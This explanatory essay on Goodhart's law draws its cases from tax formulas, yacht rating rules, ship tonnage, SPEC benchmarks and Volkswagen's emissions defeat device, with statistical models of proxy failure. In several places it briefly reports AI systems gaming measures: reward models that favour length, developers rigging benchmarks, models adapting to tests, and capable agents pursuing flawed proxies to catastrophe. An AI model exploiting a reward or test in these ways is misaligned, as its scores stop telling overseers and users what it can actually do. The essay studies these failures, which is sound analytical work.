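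In 1947 the government began taxing cars by engine capacity, which depends on both bore and stroke. A newspaper report of January 1945, *Motor Car Tax*, gives the planned rate as £1 per 100 cubic centimetres and predicts that manufacturers keen on exports will be especially pleased. Foreign buyers did not pay the British tax, so they got the drawbacks of a long stroke without the tax saving. According to the abstract of *A Review of Contemporary British Passenger Car Engines*, many designers had considered the old formula a millstone, and after it was dropped they moved towards a bore equal to, or even wider than, the stroke. A tax on capacity still favours small engines, but it does not favour any particular cylinder shape.

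### The International Offshore Rule

Yachts of different sizes can race each other under a handicap. Officials measure each boat, calculate a *rating* that estimates how fast it should be, and adjust its finishing time accordingly. So a designer can win with a boat that is no faster than its rivals if it is rated as slower. From about 1970 to the mid-1980s, most serious ocean racers sailed under the International Offshore Rule (IOR). Length and sail area raised a boat's rating, while breadth and weight lowered it.

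Officials estimated a boat's weight from the depth of its hull at certain points instead of weighing it. The yacht designer Bob Perry explains in Good Old Boat's *Idiosyncracies of the IOR* (2012) that designers therefore drew hulls that bulged out to each measuring point and ran flat between them, so that a light boat measured as a heavy one. They called this "connect the dots". Officials estimated length from the hull's girth near each end, so designers pinched the ends in. Compton's *1979 Fastnet Race* adds that the bumps and hollows made the boats hard to steer.

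One part of the rule directly discouraged stability. The rule makers wanted to stop people from building flimsy hulls and putting the weight they saved into ballast, which makes a boat stiff and fast. Officials tilted each boat slightly at the dock and measured how strongly it resisted. A boat that resisted less got a lower multiplier, down to 0.968, a reduction of about 3 per cent. Perry says the boats stayed relatively light and designers moved the ballast higher. The designer Doug Peterson bolted a pile of lead to the deck of his yacht Ganbare.

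Such tricks could give a boat a large advantage. Cascade, which had two masts and no sails ahead of the front mast, carried 800 square feet of sail but had a rated area of 300. Officials closed this loophole by the boat's second season. They amended the rule so often that a top racing yacht could be out of date after a year, and some boats lost their advantage while still half built. Designers did not always follow the rule's incentives. Several New Zealanders accepted a penalty for broad sterns because the extra speed more than made up for it.

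### What the Fastnet inquiry found

In August 1979 a Force 10 storm struck the 303 yachts in the Fastnet race, which ran from the Isle of Wight to a rock off southern Ireland and back to Plymouth. Fifteen competitors died. Crews abandoned 24 boats, five of which sank. The Royal Ocean Racing Club, which organized the race, and the Royal Yachting Association commissioned an inquiry.

The inquiry's report spent fewer than three of its 74 pages on boat design. According to Compton, it largely accepted the common opinion that severe weather had caused the trouble, "rather than any defect in the design of the boats". Compton says waves had knocked 48 per cent of the fleet flat on their sides and rolled 33 per cent further. RIB and HSC gives the numbers as 112 and 77 boats, which are only 37 and 25 per cent of those that started. The two accounts agree if Compton's percentages refer to the roughly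 233 boats whose crews answered the inquiry's questionnaire.

An appendix to the report gave stronger evidence about design by comparing two boats' *range of stability*, the angle to which a boat can heel and still right itself. A Contessa 32, an older type of design and the only boat in the smallest class to finish, had a range of 156 degrees. An IOR racer of 1976 had a range of 117 degrees, so it was much more likely to stay upside down after capsizing. The inquiry suggested only that the club consider changing its measurement rules and make it possible to exclude boats whose design indicated a lack of stability.

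Later research helps explain how the weather and the designs could both matter. The Wolfson Unit at Southampton University found that a wave at least 60 per cent as high as a boat is long will almost inevitably capsize it. For a 30-foot yacht that means an 18-foot wave, and the crews of 1979 met much larger ones. Stability affects how quickly the boat comes back up. The unit found that a yacht with a stability range of 150 degrees or more will not stay inverted, because the motion of the waves is enough to right it.

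Perry writes that no study of the race made specific findings against the IOR. This may be slightly too favourable to the rule, since *Designed For Safety* summarises a 1985 report by a joint American committee, which warned that some IOR boats might remain upside down after a capsize. Neither the comparison of two boats in 1979 nor the American warning shows how many of the fifteen people who died would have survived in boats built to another rule. Two of them died on Grimalkin, whose designer, Ron Holland, thought that even a traditional heavy cruising boat would have rolled over.

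The club introduced a new handicap system in 1983, at first alongside the IOR. Officials could now weigh the boats, which removed the reason for bulges at the measuring points, and designers were no longer penalised for putting ballast in the keel. The organisers of its successor, the International Rating Certificate, also keep the formula secret so that designers cannot build to it.

### Moorsom's reform of 1854

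The tonnage, horsepower and yacht formulas each worked only if one quantity varied with another. A ship's depth had to vary with its breadth, and a heavy yacht had to be deep at the measuring points. These relationships may have roughly held for the designs people were already building. Once money or prizes depended on the result, designers departed from them until the loss of stability or engine speed outweighed the gain.

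Parliament eventually dealt with the problem in ships by having officials measure the space inside the hull. A committee in 1821 had wanted to measure the part of the hull between the waterlines of the empty and the loaded ship, but could find no reliable way to fix those lines. Another recommended measuring the whole volume from the outside, but the resulting bill of 1850 won so little support that its sponsors withdrew it. Marine Review describes the scheme that George Moorsom proposed later that year, which became law in the Merchant Shipping Act of 1854. A ton became 100 cubic feet of internal space, a convenient number that also kept tonnages close to the old figures.

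For a ship 100 feet long and up to 16 feet deep, surveyors take up to seven cross-sections and measure the breadth at five heights in each. They combine these by Simpson's rule, which calculates the area inside a curve from evenly spaced measurements. For example, if a section 16 feet deep has breadths of 20, 20, 19, 15 and 4 feet from top to bottom, its area is 4/3 × (20 + 4 × 20 + 2 × 19 + 4 × 15 + 4), or about 269 square feet. A rectangle 20 feet wide and 16 feet deep would have an area of 320 square feet. The surveyor combines the areas of the sections in the same way to get the ship's volume, so the owner of a rounded hull pays for its actual space. The two box-shaped ships that measured 283 and 187 tons under the old formula would measure 312.5 and 320 tons under Moorsom's, so the narrow one loses its advantage.

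By 1860, according to the Britannica, ships built under the new law were on average five times as long as they were broad, compared with three and a half times before, and were shallower for their breadth. The new ships were narrower still for their length, which doesn't quite fit the Britannica's complaint about narrow ships. The fall in depth is more consistent with the change in the law. Under the old rule, owners paid for extra length but could make a ship deeper at no extra charge. The new rule charged the same for each cubic foot wherever the builder put it. Builders were also turning to iron in these years, which made long hulls easier to build, so the law does not explain all of the change.

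Moorsom's ton still measured space, although a ship carrying iron or coal reaches its weight limit before it is full. According to the 1860 article, the weight of cargo is the only correct measure of a ship's carrying power. Moorsom replied that preparing scales of weight for the existing fleet would take ten or twelve draughtsmen nine or ten years. The 1854 act also excluded some spaces from the measurement, including shelters for deck passengers. An international convention later replaced the national rules, but Baird Maritime's *The tonnage conundrum* says that serious anomalies remain. By the time the convention took effect, many ports had decided to charge ships for the area they occupied rather than for their tonnage, which gave designers a reason to keep ships short.

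## Why a measure weakens when people optimise it

The shipbuilders and yacht designers knew the formulas and drew their hulls to suit them. A measure can also mislead when nobody is trying to exploit it, because someone picks the highest score. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimisation breaks the link between a proxy and a goal. They use "regulator" to mean anyone who cannot observe the goal and so acts on the proxy, for example by accepting only what scores above a threshold.

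### The four variants

The *regressional* variant arises because every proxy contains some error, so anyone who selects for a high score also selects for a favourable error. An engineer who tests fifty batteries once each and keeps the longest-lasting will probably get a good battery that also had a lucky test, so it will run for less time in ordinary use than it did in the test.

In the *extremal* variant, the highest scores lie outside the range in which the proxy tracked the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds faster than it was built for, so the worst storms do more damage than its readings indicate. The same thing happens when a proxy relies on a simplified relationship, as the RAC's did by assuming one piston speed for all engines.

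The *causal* variant occurs when acting on the system changes the relationship between the measure and the goal. Wind speed at an empty site is a good guide to what one turbine there will produce, but filling the site with turbines slows the wind. This can happen even if the original measurement contained no error. In the crudest version, someone changes only the number, like a technician who points a fan at the temperature sensor on a hot bearing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a version in AI. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model, which learns to predict how good people will find an answer, may come to favour length. A system trained to score highly on it then writes longer answers that are no better.

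The *adversarial* variant requires a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the story, which may not be true, that British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding them. In their account, the second party finds a cause of the metric that the regulator had ignored or assumed was constant, and changes it. The depth of British ships before 1836 fits this closely, because the tonnage formula assumed that depth was half the breadth, so builders could change the depth without changing the measured tonnage. The second party can also select items before the regulator measures them. A supplier who tests a batch of bolts and sends the buyer the ten strongest has faked nothing, but the buyer can learn little about the rest by inspecting them.

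These variants often occur together. The deep hull, for example, was adversarial in motive and extremal in shape. They are still worth separating because they need different remedies. Testing each battery five times reduces random error, but it doesn't remove the error caused by pointing a fan at the sensor.

### How much of a lead is real

A little algebra gives the size of the regressional effect. Let V be a system's true value, e the error in the test, and M = V + e the score. Suppose that V and e are independent and normally distributed (on a bell curve) with means of zero, so a score of zero is average. Their variances, var(V) and var(e), measure how widely they spread. E[V | M = m] is the expected true value of a system that scores m.

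Let b = var(V) / (var(V) + var(e)), the share of the spread in scores that comes from real differences. Now take the part of V that b times the score does not account for, R = V − bM. The covariance of R and M, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is var(V) − b × (var(V) + var(e)), and the choice of b makes this zero. For normal variables like these, zero covariance means independence, so the score carries no information about R, whose average stays at zero. Since V = bM + R, it follows that:

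E[V | M = m] = m × var(V) / (var(V) + var(e))

If true value and error have equal variances, the fraction is one half. Suppose two pumps score 20 and 10 points above average. Their expected true values are 10 and 5 points above average, so half of the apparent lead is real. If value and error both have a standard deviation of 10 points, the leading pump has only about a 69 per cent chance of being better. If a more careful test reduces the error's standard deviation to a third of that of the true values, the variances are in the ratio 9 to 1 and nine-tenths of the lead is real.

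The pump with the higher score is still the better choice in both cases, so this kind of error distorts the size of the scores more than their ranking. But the ranking can also be wrong if some pumps were tested more reliably than others. A pump that scored 20 in a short trial, where half of the score reflects real performance, has an expected value of 10. One that scored 15 in a long trial, where nine-tenths does, has an expected value of 13.5 and is the better choice.

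*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the effect with a basketball team that picks players by height alone, and calls this variant the easiest to beat. The remedy is Bayes' rule, which here means multiplying each score by the fraction above. Manheim and Garrabrant say the effect cannot be avoided. Both are right, because a buyer who shrinks the scores will no longer be disappointed on average but still won't know which pumps scored well by luck. The buyer also has to know the error variance, and repeated tests of the same pump reveal only errors that vary from test to test, not an error that favours the same pump every time.

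The derivation also assumes that good and bad systems are equally likely to get a flattering error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption. If value and error have covariance c, the fraction for very high scores becomes (var(V) + c) / (var(V) + var(e) + 2c). The paper's analysis requires the value to vary more than the error, which keeps the fraction positive. Without that condition, the fraction can be negative. For example, if var(V) is 1, var(e) is 4 and c is −1.5, it is −0.25, and a higher score indicates a worse product. This could happen with helmets if the makers of the worst ones padded the landing spots most heavily, which they might well have reason to do.

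### When rare, large errors remove the gain

When errors follow a bell curve, an exceptional score is usually at least partly deserved, because very large errors are extremely rare. An error has a *heavy tail* if extreme values turn up far more often than the bell curve allows. Suppose the true quality of a machine part has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10, and the test is exact except that a faulty sensor makes one reading in a thousand 100 points too high. If an engineer keeps every part that scores above 20, the average true quality of those parts is about 23. Raising the cutoff to 40 lowers the average to about 1, because parts that truly exceed 40 are so uncommon that faulty readings outnumber them by about thirty to one. A true heavy tail always includes rarer and larger faults, so raising the cutoff further would not help.

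El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse a case in which the true value lies between 0 and 1 and the measure's error follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. The error's standard deviation is only 1/256 of the value's. As the selection threshold rises, the expected value of whatever passes it increases at first, then drops sharply, and ends where it would have been with no selection. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general version for errors that are independent of the value and have a sufficiently heavier tail. By contrast, they prove that when the error has a very light tail and the value has no upper limit, stricter selection raises the expected value without limit.

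A high correlation between metric and goal is weak reassurance, because it describes the whole field and not its extreme top. Under El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule for heavy-tailed errors, a correlation of 0.9 justifies selecting about the top half of candidates, and one of 0.99 justifies selecting about the top 14 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

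If the whole gain is lost, the buyer is no worse off than if they had chosen at random, apart from the cost of the test. The outcome can be worse than random if the poorest systems also have the most extreme errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example of this in which the expected value falls without limit. This makes moderate selection attractive. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a related result for AI agents, called Goldilocks' law: under certain conditions, an agent of limited capability can improve on the status quo by pursuing a flawed proxy, but a sufficiently capable one would cause a catastrophe.

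Researchers don't yet know how often real errors have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. They could observe only the scores and had to infer the errors from them. They also doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice.

### Rewarding one task out of two

A score can be accurate and still mislead if it covers only part of a job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to focus on the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

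In the paper's model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and an employer pays a fixed sum plus a rate for measured output. The tasks compete when effort on one makes effort on another harder for the worker, for example because both draw on the same time and attention. The model also allows for people who willingly do some work without a bonus, since otherwise the employer would have no unmeasured work to lose.

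In an invented example, a technician spends 20 hours a week repairing a factory's machines and 20 hours inspecting them. The factory can count the repairs but cannot assess the inspections. It offers a bonus of £5 for each hour's worth of repairs. The technician now spends 28 hours on repairs and 14 on inspection, and the records correctly show 40 per cent more repair work. If an hour of repair is worth £30 to the factory and an hour of inspection £50, the factory gains £240 a week from the extra repairs and loses £300 from the reduced inspection, before paying the bonus.

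Leaving aside risk and errors of measurement, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for this situation reduces to:

best bonus rate = B₁ − k × B₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values of an extra hour on the measured and the unmeasured task, and k is the number of unmeasured hours that each extra measured hour displaces. Here k is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75, and the best rate is 30 − 0.75 × 50, or −£7.50. A negative rate would be a fine for repairing machines, so in practice the factory should pay no bonus. If an hour of inspection were worth £30, the best bonus would be £7.50, a quarter of the value of an hour of repairs. The full £30 would be right only if repairs took nothing away from inspection. When one task makes the other easier, k is negative and the bonus should be above £30. Incentives should be weaker when measurement is noisy or the worker dislikes risk.

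In the extreme case, the measured and unmeasured parts of a job draw on a single pool of effort, and the job is worthless without the unmeasured part. Any bonus for the measured part then draws all the effort away from the unmeasured part, so a flat wage is best. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom reward finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Such rewards are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that home remodelling contracts may also lack them because homeowners often change the plans halfway through.

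An employer can also split the job, giving the measurable tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to another on a flat wage. The publisher of a ranking cannot usually reorganise the work of the firms it ranks, but buyers and officials can let less depend on the ranking, which is the equivalent of lowering the bonus. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI developers who divide a costly investment among several capabilities while one leaderboard scores them all. It cites Donahue and Raghavan's finding that ranking models by ordinary win rate can make them more alike.

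### When improvement is the cheapest way to raise the score

None of these results implies that rewarding a measure must spoil it. People can also raise their scores by making the improvements the measure was meant to encourage. As *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) points out, much of the theory considers only people who game a test without getting any better. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, model people who can put effort into gaming or improving, and work out when a scoring rule can steer them towards improving. They find that if any reasonable rule can do this, a weighted sum of the measured features can too. A more elaborate formula therefore doesn't remove the need to measure features that are hard to raise without improving.

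In the bicycle helmet example, the maker's choice depends on cost, and padding only the landing spot was the cheaper way to get a good score. Suppose that pad adds £1 to the cost of a helmet and better foam throughout adds £3. If the laboratory starts testing one of ten spots at random, a single pad works one time in ten, and padding all ten would cost £10. Better foam then becomes the cheapest way to get a good score, although the metric is the same and the maker is no more honest.

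*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) measures how hard it is to game a benchmark made up of many sets of tasks. It calculates how many of those sets a developer would have to include in a model's training to bring that model to the top of the ranking. The paper treats the sets as voters and the models as candidates, so training on a set resembles bribing a voter. In the worst case, no efficient algorithm can find the smallest group of sets that would work, but this gives limited protection because a developer with a large budget can train on more sets than necessary.

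### Designing a benchmark for a strategic developer

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, including Koyejo, 2026) examines how an evaluator should design a benchmark if the developer will train for whatever it expects to be tested on. In the paper's setup, the developer makes real improvements on the tasks it expects to face, without cheating, but may neglect the rest. The evaluator wants good performance on every task that matters, weighted by its importance to society, but knows only some of those tasks. The developer may know of others, for instance from its private safety tests. The evaluator first announces how it will choose and score tasks. The developer then trains a model to maximise its expected score, and the evaluator draws the tasks only after that training.

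If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer trains for that list. Truong and colleagues prove that no such list can guarantee the best model for society as long as the evaluator's knowledge is incomplete. They propose keeping the tasks private and drawing one at random. The developer then does best by training for every task it thinks might come up, in proportion to how likely it considers each one. These can include tasks the evaluator has never thought of, so keeping the tasks private may lead to broader effort when the developer knows more than the evaluator.

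With the random draw, society's loss compared with the best possible model is guaranteed to be at most 4 × B × d. B is the largest difference in score that two models can show on one task. The distance d runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the developer's beliefs about the test differ from the true importance of the tasks. If scores run from 0 to 1 and d is 0.05, the loss is at most 0.2. Once d reaches 0.25, the limit is 1, which is already the largest possible loss, so the formula guarantees nothing. The argument therefore depends heavily on what the developer believes. For example, a developer who correctly guesses that the evaluator has only arithmetic questions will train for arithmetic.

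A score from a single random task is also very noisy. Drawing more tasks makes it steadier, but in a benchmark that runs for many rounds, the developer then learns faster what the evaluator tends to ask. Truong and colleagues propose that the evaluator keep moving the test towards areas it has neglected, identified through audits and reports of failures in use. They simulated 200 rounds with tasks modelled on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The loss to society kept growing when the evaluator never corrected its test, but with corrections it rose at first and then shrank. The worst combination was revealing many tasks and updating slowly, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks operate by default.

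The simulations check the mathematics, but they model the developer as a formula, so they give no evidence of how companies would respond. Truong and colleagues also acknowledge that private tests are harder for outsiders to audit. Frequent correction also takes work. HELM, a well-known collection of language model benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years.

### Conditions under which a measure holds

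Before attaching a reward to a measure, its designer can ask someone who knows the product well for the easiest way to raise the score, and then check whether a buyer would want that change. The old tonnage rule fails this test, because a builder could add depth without adding to the dues. The Cornish duty does much better, because the stroke counter was in a locked box. Insulating a boiler was probably easier than falsifying a month's records, and it saved the owner coal.

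Whether people raise a score by improving the technology or by gaming the measure can change as the technology matures. The owner of a steam engine that wasted half its coal could honestly double its duty, the work it did per unit of coal. Once engineers have made the easy improvements, each further gain takes more effort, while gaming may take no more than before. Good results in a measure's early years are therefore weak evidence that it will stay reliable.

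The qualities that a measure omits matter most when they compete with the ones it includes. If work on the measured qualities also improves the omitted ones, a strong reward does little harm. If it takes effort away from them, the designer has to measure them too, set minimum requirements for them, or weaken the reward.

Random error matters most when the competitors are close together. In the pump example, nine-tenths of a lead was real when the variance of the true values was nine times that of the error. If the weaker makers drop out and the variance of the true values falls to equal that of the error, only half of a lead is real, even though the test is the same. Testing the leaders again under fresh conditions protects a buyer against this and against rare large errors, but not against a maker who has prepared for the second test. A measure is more likely to stay reliable against such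 makers if they cannot predict the exact test, and if the people who run it revise it when high-scoring products fail in use.

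## How computers, car emissions and crash protection were tuned to the test

A manufacturer that knows exactly how a test will run can prepare for it. Computer companies had the source code of the programs used to time their machines. Carmakers knew how fast a car would go at each second of a laboratory emissions test, and which corner of the car would hit the barrier in a crash test. Some manufacturers made real improvements that were smaller than their scores suggested, and one committed fraud. Some fixes to the tests worked much better than others.

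### The SPEC suite and matrix300

In the 1980s computer makers advertised speed as a multiple of an older machine, the VAX-11/780, but nobody controlled which programs they used for the comparison. Case (1992), in *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released*, describes how industry representatives formed the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) to fix this. In October 1989 it released ten programs, most of them in everyday use, including a compiler (which turns source code into instructions for the processor) and a circuit simulator. A machine's ratio on each program was the VAX's running time divided by its own. The overall score, the SPECmark, was the geometric mean of the ten ratios:

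SPECmark = (r₁ × r₂ × … × r₁₀)^(1/10)

One of the ten, matrix300, did nothing but multiply matrices, and spent 99 per cent of its time on a single line of code. A processor works quickly on numbers held in its cache, a small fast memory, but has to wait for numbers from main memory. matrix300 originally worked through long rows and columns, so numbers had usually left the cache by the time the processor needed them again. Compiler writers used a technique called blocking, which rearranges the loops so that the processor finishes all its work on a small block of each matrix before moving on. This gives the same answer but uses main memory far less often.

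*The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a textbook supplement, compares an IBM workstation's results with an ordinary compiler and an enhanced one. The enhanced compiler made matrix300 more than nine times faster but had essentially no effect on the speed of eight of the other nine programs. With it, the workstation ran matrix300 about 730 times as fast as the VAX, and the other programs about 30 to 140 times as fast.

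A ninefold gain on one of the ten programs multiplies the SPECmark by 9^(1/10), or about 1.25. Two otherwise identical computers could therefore have scores about 25 per cent apart because one came with a better compiler for matrix multiplication. Case calls blocking legitimate and an important advance in compilers, and it would have helped a physicist who often multiplied large matrices. But matrix300 carried too much weight, so the score exaggerated how much blocking helped most users. SPEC had included the program partly to exercise a computer's memory system, which it hardly did once compilers used blocking.

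### SPEC's new programs and tuning rules

SPEC dropped matrix300 from the suites it released in January 1992. It replaced the six programs that did mainly decimal arithmetic with fourteen, some of which still multiplied matrices. This change reduced the effect of a ninefold jump on one program from a 44 per cent rise in the average to 17 per cent. SPEC also moved the programs' input data into separate files, because matrix300 had included its data in the program text, where an aggressive compiler could use it to work out much of the answer before the timed run began.

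Changing the programs affected some machines much more than others. On decimal arithmetic, an IBM workstation scored 40 per cent lower on the new suite than on the old, while a Sun workstation scored 17 per cent lower. If the IBM had led the Sun by a fifth on the old suite, it would have trailed on the new one. Matrix300 accounted for only part of the difference, since SPEC had changed other programs too. Many sellers kept quoting their 1989 scores because they were higher.

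Makers soon found other ways to raise their scores. Some used a compiler option that converted all of a program's short numbers to longer ones, which their processors handled faster. A customer with large arrays would have had to buy extra memory to get the same benefit. In a newsgroup message, *Re: gcc as benchmark?*, Mashey (1995) observed that even good benchmarks degrade as compiler writers make "frenzied efforts to crack them". He distinguished this from natural improvements in compilers, which he thought had ended matrix300's usefulness.

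SPEC's rules came to make the same distinction. Its 1995 suite required a baseline score, for which a maker had to compile all the programs in the same language with the same few options. Makers could also publish a "peak" score, for which they could choose options for each program separately. An optimisation had to help a wider class of programs than the benchmark, and SPEC published makers' explanations of the options they had used. It retired that suite in July 2000, after releasing a successor.

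Enforcing the rule on optimisations takes judgment, because a compiler writer can describe almost any trick as general. In 2024 SPEC decided that a version of Intel's compiler contained an optimisation aimed at one program in its 2017 suite. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* reports that SPEC attached a note to more than 2,600 published results, effectively invalidating them. SPEC was willing to act against a large manufacturer, but buyers had been able to use the results before it did.

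A newer suite was in use by May 2026. *SPEC CPU 2026 Workload Analysis (INT Rate)*, by an independent tester at jia.je, examines a part of it that contains code from the chess program Stockfish. Letting the compiler use one extra processor instruction cut a run from 47 seconds to 44. A chess player could make the same change at home and get a similar benefit.

### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

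In a laboratory emissions test, a car's driving wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a set pattern of speeds and hardly touches the steering wheel. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software for its diesel cars that recognised these conditions from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs.

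Researchers at West Virginia University came across the problem when they drove three diesel cars on American roads with measuring equipment on board. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, had commissioned the work, partly in the hope of showing Europeans how clean American diesels were. In 2014 the researchers reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed in the laboratory. Two cars were too few to show how common the problem was, but the large gap between their laboratory and road results needed an explanation.

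Volkswagen first blamed technical faults and offered a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars, still found high emissions, and kept asking questions. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted the deception, which affected about 11 million cars worldwide. According to an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, the company had adapted to "the measurement regime rather than to the regulatory objective behind it", and AI models may adapt to a test without anyone telling them to.

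The compiler tuned for SPEC's matrix300 benchmark also sped up matrix multiplication in other programs, but Volkswagen's software turned down the emissions controls outside the test, which removed the benefit the test had recorded. A stricter laboratory limit would not have helped, because the software could have turned the controls up further for the test and down again afterwards.

### Real-driving emissions tests

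The Volkswagen case drew attention to the *portable emissions measurement system*, a set of instruments that a tester attaches to a car's exhaust pipe. It measures the concentration of each pollutant and the flow of exhaust, usually every second, while a satellite receiver records the route. Multiplying concentration by flow gives the mass emitted each second, and dividing the total mass by the distance driven gives grams per kilometre. A car that emits 1.6 grams of nitrogen oxides over 20 kilometres averages 80 milligrams per kilometre, the European Union's limit for new diesel cars.

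The EU had been working on an on-road test before the scandal, and made it a condition of approval for new models from September 2017. The car has to drive for 90 to 120 minutes in town, on country roads and on motorways. Traffic, weather and gradients vary within set bounds, so the maker cannot know the exact speeds in advance. Because this makes results less repeatable, legislators allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit at first, and about 1.4 times from 2020. Measurement error in the portable instruments could account for only part of the first allowance.

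Other makers' cars needed an on-road test too. When the British government tested diesel cars on the road in 2016, those approved to the latest standard averaged about 500 milligrams per kilometre, six times the limit. It found no test-detecting software like Volkswagen's in other makers' cars, but some makers reduced pollution control in cold weather, which they said protected the engine. Roadside measurements of passing traffic have since found much lower emissions from diesels approved under the on-road rules. Better exhaust equipment made the difference, but makers had much less reason to fit it, or to keep it running, when only the laboratory test counted.

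### The gap in official fuel consumption

The on-road test sets limits for pollutants such as nitrogen oxides but not for carbon dioxide (CO₂), which depends on how much fuel a car burns. Official fuel and CO₂ figures still come from the laboratory, and for many years the gap between those figures and what drivers got on the road grew, mostly by legal means. Under the old test, the New European Driving Cycle, a car covered about 11 kilometres at gentle speeds with the air conditioning off. Carmakers could choose favourable tyres, a light version of the model and a fully charged battery.

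The *gap* is the percentage by which CO₂ emissions on the road exceed the official figure. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) trace it from 2001 in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values*, a report for the ICCT. For earlier years they use fuel logs that German drivers kept on a website, and for recent years they use data from meters inside the cars.

| Year of registration | Laboratory test | Source of road figures | Gap, petrol and diesel cars | Gap, plug-in hybrids |
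|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | old | drivers' logs | 4% | – |
| 2016 | old | drivers' logs | about 37% | – |
| 2018 | new | drivers' logs | about 8% | – |
| 2021 | new | on-board meters | 18% | 265% |
| 2022 | new | on-board meters | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | new | on-board meters | 19% | 401% |

The petrol and diesel column includes non-plug-in hybrids. The new test is the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which the EU phased in from 2017. Clean Energy Wire (2024) presents it as a response to the Volkswagen scandal, but the European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) says the growing CO₂ gap motivated the change. The Commission estimates that the new test about halved the gap, from around 40 per cent.

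The jump from 8 to 18 per cent in the table comes largely from the change of data source. For cars registered from 2021 to 2023, the drivers' logs show a gap of only 11 to 12 per cent. People who log their fuel mostly drive their own cars, while the meters also cover company cars. Clean Energy Wire reports an ICCT finding that the gap grew by 80 per cent in five years, which means a rise from about 8 to 14 per cent in the logs as the ICCT then analysed them. The gap is probably still growing, though slowly. Only 13 per cent of 2023 cars reported meter data, and Díaz and colleagues corrected for the mix of cars that did. Their corrected gap for that year is 19 per cent, compared with nearly 23 per cent without the correction.

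Even a stable gap can mislead a buyer, because it differs between makers. Among petrol cars registered in 2021, the Commission found average gaps from 10 to 32 per cent. A car with an official figure of 120 grams per kilometre and a gap of 32 per cent would emit about 158 grams on the road, more than the 143 or so emitted by a car with an official figure of 130 grams and a gap of 10 per cent. The Commission cautions that several factors may explain the differences between makers. Heavy cars, for example, have larger gaps in grams than light ones.

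For climate policy, total emissions matter more than how cars rank against each other. The EU sets each maker a target for the average official CO₂ figure of its new cars, and makers that exceed it pay a penalty. The European Commission found that two carmakers and two van makers exceeded their targets for vehicles registered in 2024. Díaz and colleagues estimate that official emissions from new cars fell by 28 per cent between 2018 and 2023, while their emissions on the road fell by 15 per cent. Excluding electric cars, official emissions fell by 16 per cent and road emissions by only 1 per cent. Nearly all the reduction on the road therefore came from people buying electric cars rather than from more efficient engines.

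### On-board meters and plug-in hybrids

Every new petrol, diesel or hybrid car registered in the EU since 2021 has had to carry a device that records its lifetime fuel use and distance. Garages read the device during a service, inspectors read it during roadworthiness checks, and some cars send the data to the car manufacturer wirelessly. The European Environment Agency now has usable records from about 9.9 million vehicles, including just over 9 million cars.

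The Commission's first results covered only about 7 per cent of new cars registered in 2021. These cars came mostly from a few makers and were heavier than average. The Commission reported a gap of 21.2 per cent for petrol and diesel together. Using data from 42 per cent of that year's cars, Díaz and colleagues estimated the gap at about 18 per cent.

The meters' most important finding concerns plug-in hybrids, which run on a battery that the owner can charge and on a petrol or diesel engine. Their official emissions depend on the *utility factor*, the share of distance that regulators expect owners to drive on electricity. In simplified form:

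official CO₂ = (1 − utility factor) × CO₂ with the engine running

If a plug-in hybrid emits 150 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre on its engine and its utility factor, the assumed share of distance driven on electricity, is 0.8, its official figure is 30 grams. If the owner drives only a fifth of the distance on electricity, the car emits 120 grams, four times as much. Changing the speeds used in the laboratory test would not correct this, because the error comes from an assumption about how often people plug in.

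In September 2026 Transport & Environment (T&E) analysed data for 220,000 plug-in hybrids registered in 2024. Its *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* reports average emissions of 145 grams per kilometre on the road and 24 in official tests. A year earlier the figures were 138 and 28, a ratio of about five. Most of the rise in the ratio came from the fall in the official figure, since 138 is already nearly six times 24. Regulators assume that owners of cars with a longer electric range drive more on electricity, so larger batteries may have lowered the official figures without changing how often people charged their cars. T&E campaigns for stricter rules, but its numbers come from official data. By its count, plug-in hybrids still emit 14 per cent less on the road than ordinary combustion cars.

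### Crash ratings and the passenger side

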